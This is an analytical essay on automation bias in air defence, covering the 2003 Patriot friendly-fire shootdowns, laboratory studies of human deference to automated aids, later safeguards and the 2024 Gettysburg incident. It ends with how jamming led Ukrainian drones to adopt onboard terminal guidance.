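According to Hawley, Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate the 2003 shootdowns because he thought Patriot crews had shown an "absolute trust in automation". Psychologists had been studying that kind of trust since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. In their experiments, people who supervised a machine missed problems they would otherwise have caught, and followed instructions they had good reason to doubt. It is harder to say how often this happens in combat, or how often it is a mistake, because a crew that trusts a reliable machine will usually be right.

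### Four ways a check can fail

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. Its managers had strong evidence that the accounting software was faulty, but they found it easier to believe that these people were thieves.

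Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention. In 2016 a driver died in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Investigators found that he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to put his hands on the wheel, so he was not checking the system's decisions against his own judgement.

An operator can watch a screen closely and still lack situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The crew that shot down the Tornado was watching its display, but knew little about the airspace beyond its own radar.

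Operators who rely on automation can gradually lose the skill to work without it. In 2009, ice on an Air France jet over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, did not recognise the stall despite an alarm, and crashed. Many other warnings had confused them, but the crash also raised concern that pilots who rarely fly by hand in difficult conditions forget how to do it.

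These problems make one another worse, but they need different remedies. An alarm can rouse an inattentive operator, a data link can fill in missing information, and practice can restore a skill. Automation bias is harder to correct because an operator may have contrary evidence in view and still follow the machine. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's output when it is right. The crew of the *Vincennes* did something like this when it acted on a shouted report instead of the altitude shown on its consoles.

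### Missed events and wrong commands

The psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful, and reported the results to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

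The aid was silent during six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The experimenters had told them beforehand that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not always right.

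The students guessed that the aid caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain their deference well. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, so many of them had probably handed it part of the job. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have kept it.

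Skitka then tried four remedies on another 144 students:

- Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference.
- Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made none either.
- Telling students that they must check each instruction did not significantly reduce their errors.
- Explaining automation bias to them cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events.

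The second crew member's failure matters for weapons like Patriot, which has two people at consoles. Skitka gave that person 75 multiplication problems to do during the task, so the result is weak evidence about a partner whose only job is to check, though soldiers at a second console have other work too.

Holding people to account may work better. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a later experiment by Skitka and two colleagues, in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Cummings worries that weapon displays have the opposite effect, acting as a "moral buffer" that lets operators feel the machine is in charge and distances them from the harm they do. The argument draws on research into obedience and killing at a distance, and nobody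 had tested it on weapon crews.

### Experiments with military decisions

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied a decision that US Navy operators would soon have to make. A new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile could change target in flight, so when a new target appeared, operators would have to decide quickly which missile to divert. Sixty-four students made this choice using a printed grid that showed how long they had to redirect each missile, once with a computer's ranking of the options and once without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because their briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

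The ranking made the students faster but no more accurate overall. They gave significantly more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Wrong advice did not slow them down, which suggests that many did not stop to compare it with the briefing. Cummings and Guerlain therefore split the task in their next prototype. The computer would find the missiles that could reach the target, a tedious search it could do reliably, but it would not recommend one.

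*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on who is most likely to defer, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

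When an algorithm advised them, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates measure reliance, not necessarily bias. Respondents also changed their answers more often for a human analyst with "extensive testing and training" than for an algorithm with the same description, although they deferred more to the algorithm when both were still in training.

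Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less bias. They study military technology and responsible uses of AI, which may explain the difference, but the experiment could not establish the cause. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

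Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their 135 participants played drone operators. In each round they saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second, and then had to remember how one had been marked. A talking humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

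The task was a memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to copy real targeting. The participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers and never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so it was not foolish to give some weight to a second opinion. The experiment still shows how quickly a human check on a machine loses its value when the person is unsure and cannot tell good advice from bad.

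### Does time pressure make it worse?

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people defer more to automated systems. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the pathologists repeated the task with an AI program's estimates in view. Both times, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

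The pathologists replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the program at a rate of about 7 per cent. Under time pressure, these errors were no more frequent, but they were larger. The pathologists also moved further towards the program's estimate when hurried, though they still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates. More experienced pathologists relied on the program less. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure had increased reliance on automation in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others.

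The effort it takes to disagree with an automated system may matter as much as time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Weapon crews also find it easier to agree than to disagree. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode can accept a target by pressing one button, but has to call another unit to question it. In automatic mode, accepting the target takes no action.

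### From the laboratory to the console

None of these experiments involved a crew in charge of a real weapon, and some probably exaggerate the problem because they tested students who had an hour or two of training and nothing at stake. The specialists and cadets seem to have done better. But Skitka mentions a parallel study in which automation bias persisted among trained pilots working in airline-style crews of two.

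In another respect, laboratory results may understate the problem. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, so the students had regular reminders that it could fail, while a weapon crew may go years without seeing a serious error. In a 2016 review quoted in Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that improving the software would make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

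The students could also check the aid against gauges that never failed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such gauge, only an unanswered IFF challenge that seemed to confirm the false label. Some apparent deference in combat occurs because operators have no other information. The experiments are good evidence that people defer to machines and that reminders to check do little to stop them, but the experimental error rates cannot be applied to a battery at war.

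### The laboratory's causal model for Patriot

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the crews' trust back to decisions that other people had made years earlier. Its model runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers automated functions without working out what operators would have to do, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together.
2. They left a known fault in classifying tracks partly uncorrected, and training did not warn crews about it.
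3. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 strengthened a culture of trusting the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default.
4. Training by drill gave crews and their commanders false confidence.
5. Units put inexperienced people in key posts, where they had little knowledge of their own to set against the computer's.
6. The operators developed automation bias. They monitored the system less carefully and tended to do what it recommended.
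7. When the computer presented friendly aircraft as missiles, nobody stopped the engagements.

Hawley warned against blaming the operators, who had largely done what the Army had trained them to do, so telling crews to be more careful would not change the first five steps.

The model persuasively explains why a false track would go unchallenged. It does not explain why only two of the American engagements went wrong, since batteries across the force shared the same software, culture and style of training. The team also built it after the event, so the links between the steps are informed judgements that nobody has tested separately. The model fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. In Hawley's later account, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not mean to fire. That was a failure to keep track of the system's mode, which is more a loss of situation awareness than excessive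 trust.

A similar question about operators and their superiors arose over Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who described Lavender, an AI system that listed suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues say the reports of approval within seconds are probably wrong, and attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If officers did approve names that quickly because their orders allowed it, the check would have been just as weak, but because of policy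 rather than automation bias.

### How far was the trust justified?

American Patriot batteries fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft in 2003, so the computer's "missile" label was right in nine of 11 firings. If Iraq had launched only one of those missiles and the batteries had made the same two errors, the label would have been right in one firing out of three. The software would be just as likely to mistake a friendly jet for a missile, but a crew would have much less reason to believe the label.

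The difference comes from the base rate, which here means how common real missiles are among all the objects the radar follows. The share of correct firings is:

real missiles engaged ÷ (real missiles engaged + friendly aircraft engaged)

The number of friendly aircraft engaged depends on how many fly past and how often the computer misidentifies one. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties. Batteries attacked only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but almost one in five of their firings was a mistake. Pilots care about the risk to each flight, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a target displayed as a missile really is one.

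Crews could not have learned that from experience. About 40 American batteries were in action for 30 days and made two false engagements, an average of one for every 600 days a battery spent at war. Nearly every crew would therefore have gone home without making one.

The 82 per cent figure overstates the reliability of the label shown to the crew that fired on the Tornado. All nine correct firings were against ballistic missiles, but the Tornado was labelled an anti-radiation missile, and Iraq fired none of those at coalition ground forces. The only firing at a target with that label was an error.

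Counting only engagements also leaves out every false track at which nobody fired, such as missiles that appeared on operators' screens when none were in the air. If there had been 20 of these, for example, the label would have been right nine times out of 31. The count also omits real missiles that the computer labelled correctly but no American battery attacked, and including them would raise the share of correct labels. No public source gives the size of either group, so the label's true reliability is unknown.

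A crew may be right to fire even when the target is probably not a missile. Suppose a real missile would kill ten soldiers, a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and interceptors never miss. Firing then leads to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds one in six. A crew that follows the computer and fires when that chance is one in three is making a defensible choice.

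More information can change that choice. Suppose the crew calls a neighbouring unit, which reports a friendly aircraft at that position, and such a report is ten times as likely when the track is friendly than when it is a missile. The odds of a real missile fall from 1:2 to 1:20, a probability of just under 5 per cent, and the crew should hold its fire. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had only a relayed radio link to their battalion. They had about a minute to make such a call according to the British account, and less than ten seconds according to Hawley's.

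## Which air-defence safeguards lasted after 2003

After the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the Air Force changed who could authorise a launch, and the Army added pre-launch checks and revised its training. Some of these safeguards changed what happened at the console, but others were orders, lessons or equipment that made no difference when someone was about to fire at the wrong aircraft.

Most public information about the Patriot reforms comes from Hawley, who kept working with the system and assessed the reforms in 2017. The best evidence since then concerns the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Navy published its investigation a year later.

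### Who may authorise a launch

After the Air Force withdrew the batteries' right to fire in self-defence, a battery could fire only if the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the engagement.

Under this rule, an isolated crew could not act on a false label unless somebody outside the battery, probably with a wider view of the airspace, agreed. Patriots hit no friendly aircraft during the rest of the war, but they also fired no missiles, so nobody learned whether the controllers could tell a real missile from a jet mislabelled as one.

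Any estimate of how many aircraft the rule saved is a guess. Batteries had shot down two in the first two weeks of the invasion. At that rate, they would have shot down about two more in the remaining 16 days of the period the Defense Science Board examined. But the rate may have fallen even without the rule, since crews may have had fewer false alarms once Iraq stopped launching missiles.

Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, so the decision largely prevented Patriot from doing its main job. In the earlier example of a missile detected 100 kilometres away, a battery had 19 seconds to decide. A request that goes through the battalion to an Air Force controller and back takes four messages. At five seconds each, the messages alone take 20 seconds, not counting the time the controller needs to consider the request.

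Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, which Hawley attributes to luck, so the danger of making crews wait for permission to fire was never tested. American batteries had engaged nine missiles in the previous two weeks. If Iraq had kept up that pace, crews would have needed permission to engage about ten more, and one missile landing on a crowded camp could have killed more people than the two shootdowns did.

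Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, so central authority lasted longer than most wartime improvisations. It is also the safeguard that a heavy attack would strain most, because commanders would have to give batteries permission in advance, which restores the danger the restrictions were meant to reduce, or accept that some missiles will arrive while batteries wait for approval. Approval from above is a real check only if the person giving it has separate information, which the task force commander who approved the attack on Iran Air 655 did not have.

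### Extra checks and the software

Hawley thought the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. The Army modified the system's "kill chain", the sequence of steps and people between detecting a target and firing at it, to add oversight of decisions to engage. This gave someone a reason to question a false track, which in 2003 could go from the radar to a launch in under a minute without serious challenge.

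Hawley does not describe the new steps, so it is hard to say how much protection they give or how long they take. Every check uses some of the time available for the decision. A crew probably has time for several checks against an aircraft, which may be in view for minutes, but may not have time for even one against a ballistic missile.

The evidence on software is more discouraging. When the Army tested upgrades to Patriot's software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had not trained for. Testers try to provoke failures, and Hawley gives no counts, so we can infer little from these incidents about how often they would happen in a war. But they show that at least some crews still did not catch the computer's mistakes, a problem the Army had failed to examine before 2003.

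Hawley blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall". Officials fix the detailed requirements at the start, and most serious evaluation takes place shortly before a formal review, when the system is nearly finished. By then the programme lacks the time and money for a redesign, so operators usually have to work around any faults that testers find. Hawley saw the same pattern in the programmes for Patriot's successors.

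### Training and experience

The Army changed what it teaches Patriot crews. Trainees now face incidents similar to the two shootdowns, and instructors encourage them to query the system and teach them how to confirm or reject its label for a track. In Skitka's experiment, a reminder to verify had no effect. The Patriot training is more substantial because it gives operators something specific to do.

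The Army, however, added these lessons to the old courses and to units' collective training without making either much longer. Hawley judged the total still too short for a job as complex as operating Patriot. The Army had not adopted proposals for new training methods and goals. Rehearsing the accidents of 2003 should help crews recognise a descending jet with a broken IFF set, but it may not help them recognise errors that no scenario includes. The software tests suggest that crews struggled with such errors.

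More simulator time would help only partly. People who supervise an automated system matter most in extreme situations, and Hawley points out that these are the hardest to reproduce in training.

Operator experience changed less than any other safeguard. An expert operator can notice that a track looks wrong even when no procedure covers it, and the Army's board of inquiry had wanted more expert crews. In 2017 soldiers still did not stay in hands-on air battle jobs long enough to become truly proficient, because routine personnel practices kept moving them to other jobs. This was probably harder to fix than training. A new training scenario takes up a few days of a course, while keeping people at a console for years would mean changing how the Army posts and promotes them.

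Some organisations keep their people wary of rare failures. Hawley's examples include air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines. He notes that several had to build their own subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations. In his view, Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 or in 2017.

This is one insider's assessment, and it contains no figures for course lengths or time in post. Hawley had also spent years recommending changes that the Army only partly made, which could lead him to dwell on the gaps. But he credits the Army with the improvements it made, and his complaint about crew experience is specific enough that the Army could easily refute it if it were wrong.

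### Two services, two habits

The Army's choices look less inevitable next to the Navy's. In a 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis, which has much the same automatic functions.

| | Army practice on Patriot | Navy practice on Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode covers the whole task | The crew can separately activate rules that send IFF challenges, label tracks or delete apparent clutter |
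| Automatic firing | The default in Army guidance from 2002 | Available through a rule called "Auto-Special", but the Navy prefers people to decide |
| People | Operators with a habit of trusting the system | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can identify a track by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills | A 1991 manual that warns of faulty equipment and calls training a never-ending process |
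| Mistaken shootdowns discussed | Two coalition aircraft in 2003 | Iran Air 655 in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human. They treat the *Vincennes* incident as proof that the Navy's approach can fail too, particularly under extreme stress.

The comparison is useful because it separates the equipment from the way people use it, but it relies on a Navy manual from 1991 and Army guidance from 2002, so it describes the Army before its reforms. The two services also face different threats. The Army was using Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement than most of what a ship's crew sees. Both services have had too few accidents to show which approach leads to fewer mistakes.

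The difference between the two services may also be smaller than it appears. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. If so, people made the firing decision in both services, and the outcome depended on whether they questioned the track's identification.

The Navy's manual warns that IFF equipment may be working badly, and advises a crew that gets no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time is short, though, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A hurried Aegis crew that followed this advice would treat a missing reply much as Patriot's software did.

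### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024. A month later *Gettysburg* was running air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group, which carried out its first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen on 21 December. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, and commanders switched more fighter jets to defending the ships.

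At about 23:25 Greenwich time that night, as some of these fighters were returning to land on the carrier, *Gettysburg* fired a missile at an F/A-18. Within about a minute it fired another at a second F/A-18. It also targeted a third without firing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs these events from the Navy's 152-page report.

The two people in the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was heading for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The missile aimed at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

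The captain decided to fire, so a person was in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, that he had little awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy blacked out much of the published report, so the public cannot follow his reasoning in detail.

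#### Identification equipment that nobody knew was failing

A returning fighter proved that it was friendly mainly by answering IFF challenges and by reporting its position and identity over Link 16, a data link between ships and aircraft. Both systems had been unreliable on *Gettysburg* for weeks. Watchstanders told investigators that old IFF replies stayed on the display, replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted code that succeeded Mode 4) did not appear, and replies did not match tracks from other ships. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shootdown.

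The faulty equipment might not have led to a launch if the crew had known about it. The War Zone reports that the crew on watch did not know the IFF system was not working, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. When the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. If they had known about the faults, they could have expected a friendly jet to appear as "unknown" too.

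The Tornado crew died in 2003 after a similar inference, though the fault then was probably in the aircraft. On *Gettysburg* it was in the ship's equipment, which is worse because it can prevent the ship from recognising any friendly aircraft. That may be why the cruiser targeted three jets instead of one.

Press reports are inconsistent about whether equipment failed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed, but then describes the IFF malfunction among the causes. A Navy spokesman told Task & Purpose that the ship had "material deficiencies" in both IFF and the equipment that shows where friendly aircraft are. The spokesman's account is far better supported.

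A senior Navy officer said that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown. Mode 4's faults had gone for years without a proper fix before 2003, but the Navy acted quickly after it lost an aircraft.

#### A crew that had barely worked with the aircraft it protected

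Joint training should have taught *Gettysburg*'s crew what a normal return to the carrier looked like, but the cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. One official in the group recalled that they ticked items off a list and had no chance to retry anything that did not work.

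*Gettysburg*, the ship that fired, was also in charge of air defence. It had rejoined the group three days before the shootdown, and its crew took no part in planning the strikes. Many of those on watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return, so its crew knew less about friendly flights than the carrier's crew did. Putting one unit in charge protects friendly aircraft only when that unit is well informed.

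Several smaller problems coincided with the jets' return. The watch was changing, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault of its own.

Other people on board could still have objected. The Navy calls this "forceful backup", and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists its absence among the causes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators found "multiple data points" indicating friendly aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, people at several levels failed to notice warning signs or speak up, and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

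That last finding weakens the idea that the Navy is biased towards the human. The Navy kept the decision with a person and surrounded him with qualified sailors, but they still deferred to their displays. On *Vincennes*, the crew had believed one another over displays that were correct. People evidently don't learn when to trust a machine just by being left to make the decisions.

#### Five minutes without an order

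The last safeguard was the ability to stop firing. At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the system had shown as an anti-ship missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, even if it came too late to save the first jet.

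The Navy had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", and standard commands for breaking off an engagement. Everyone involved had a formal way to stop the ship from firing, but nobody worked out what was happening in time to use it.

The crew's fear was reasonable. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and the ship's strike group had come under fire that night. If an anti-ship missile is real, a captain who waits for certainty may lose hundreds of sailors. But investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him, some of which was already on the ship.

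The Navy replaced the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The Washington Times notes that he had finished a standard two-year tour and that the report does not say whether the Navy dismissed him, though several outlets wrote that it had relieved him. Officials refused to publish any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame and wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the group.

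The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Some of the aviators doubted the Navy would act at all. Investigators found that details of the shootdown reached social media partly because the aircrew were upset that nobody was correcting the problem.

### Friendly shootdowns in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged this.

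That statement suggested a ground-based missile battery, but later reports pointed to a pilot. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story in which three people familiar with initial reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have been responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones, but says CENTCOM had not confirmed this.

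If a battery fired, the case resembles those of 2003, with a ground crew or its computer misidentifying a track. If a pilot fired, it has little to do with automated air defence and more to do with whether Kuwaiti and American aircraft could identify each other. American fighter pilots made a similar mistake in April 1994, when they shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Sending aircraft to look at a contact, as the old Aegis manual advised, is therefore not a complete safeguard when the contact's IFF set is silent.

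An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at ships in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it, but it remains unclear whether they hit it. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

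No public account attributes any of these losses to an American Patriot battery. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged up to early October, and gives friendly fire as the cause for only the three F-15Es. The list may change because some details are classified and some causes may be uncertain.

This is mildly encouraging for the Patriot reforms, because the war combined ballistic missiles with crowded skies, which crews had failed to handle in 2003. But even in 2003, Patriots shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, so a war could pass without such an accident even if nothing had improved. A fair test would require data on how many friendly flights passed within range of the batteries, how often the computer labelled one as a missile, and who stopped the launch.

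## How jamming takes the operator out of a drone's final approach

The crews of the Patriot batteries and of *Gettysburg* misjudged what was on their screens but could still send commands to their weapons. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose that ability mid-flight, when the enemy jams the radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Both armies have responded partly with terminal guidance, onboard steering that takes over in the last part of the flight towards a target a person has already chosen. The drone can then reach its target without the link, but nobody can watch its approach or call it off.

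In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones carried out over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes in this war (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank, expected Ukraine to build seven million drones that year.

### Where the link breaks

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers, a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's video through goggles and flies the drone into the target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. The drones described in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot steered by the video and a navigator's spoken directions. If the link to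 the drone failed, the pilot lost both the video and control of the drone.

The link can fail at every stage of the flight:

1. At take-off, the drone needs a free radio channel. As many as a dozen teams may compete for a handful of them, and two drones on the same channel usually crash. Ukrainian jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones.
2. On the way, the drone may cross an area that powerful jammers cover from a distance. A hill between pilot and drone can also block the signal.
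3. As the drone descends towards the target, buildings and other obstacles weaken the signal further.
4. In the last 200 to 300 metres, it may come within range of a portable jammer that protects a vehicle or position.

The figure for portable jammers comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for which CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Armies once kept such jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 the jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones*.

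Even a working link can be slow. CSIS's interviewees described delays of two to three seconds. A car at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at where the car was.

When the link fails completely, an ordinary drone either falls or keeps flying straight, according to BusinessWorld. Pilots who expected to lose the signal near the ground learned to climb, point the drone at the target and let it coast the rest of the way. They had therefore lost control of the last few seconds of flight even before anyone installed a guidance computer.

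By Jajcay's count, enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent. Some of these losses were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on flying where Russian jammers were almost certainly running.

### How the computer takes over

CSIS describes two guidance systems in use on the front, the VGI-9 and a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Both work in much the same way:

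1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by hand. On the VGI-9, the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If it gets too bad, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side of the jammed area.
2. The pilot looks for a target in a magnified part of the picture.
3. The pilot marks it. On The Fourth Law's module, this means flipping a switch, and a red square appears around the target.
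4. One algorithm follows the object from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network, software trained on example images, keeps redrawing the object's outline as it moves.
5. If the link survives, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the aim towards, for example, a tank's thinner armour. If it fails, the computer steers to impact.

The method works because the pilot can mark a target from outside the range of the jammer protecting it. An early version of The Fourth Law's system covered the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a Le Monde report cited by RBC-Ukraine. By July 2026, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported a distance of up to 1,000 metres and target speeds of up to 80 kilometres an hour. The module cost $50 to $100 when CSIS looked at it, a modest addition to a sortie that Jajcay priced at about $500.

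Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target to mark. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so drones lost their link soon after launch. Cruise control partly solves this problem if the drone is already pointing the right way.

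The computer can also lose the target. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last minute into a pile of debris. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA, a policy institute, that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. His operators therefore double-check each lock, which they can do only while they can still see the drone's video.

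Some systems can recognise objects as well as follow a marked patch of the image. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he roughly marked a car during the approach, the system would move the mark onto it. The pilot still chooses the target, but the software now helps determine which object the drone hits, a step towards drones that select targets themselves.

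Terminal guidance spread quickly after a slow start. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. In June 2025 ISW judged that neither side was using such drones at scale, and a Ukrainian developer called the technology "raw". By November 2025, Ukraine had installed some systems in thousands of drones. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys well behind the front. In August 2026 Small Wars Journal (2026) called flying without a constant live link "fairly common" in Ukraine. None of these sources gives the share of all drones that now carry terminal guidance.

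### What the pilot loses with the link

Suppose a pilot marks a van from 1,000 metres away and the signal fails a moment later. A drone flying at 30 metres per second will reach the van in 33 seconds if the van is parked. If the van is driving away at 80 kilometres an hour, the drone gains less than 8 metres on it each second. The drone then needs more than two minutes to catch the van, which travels nearly three kilometres in that time.

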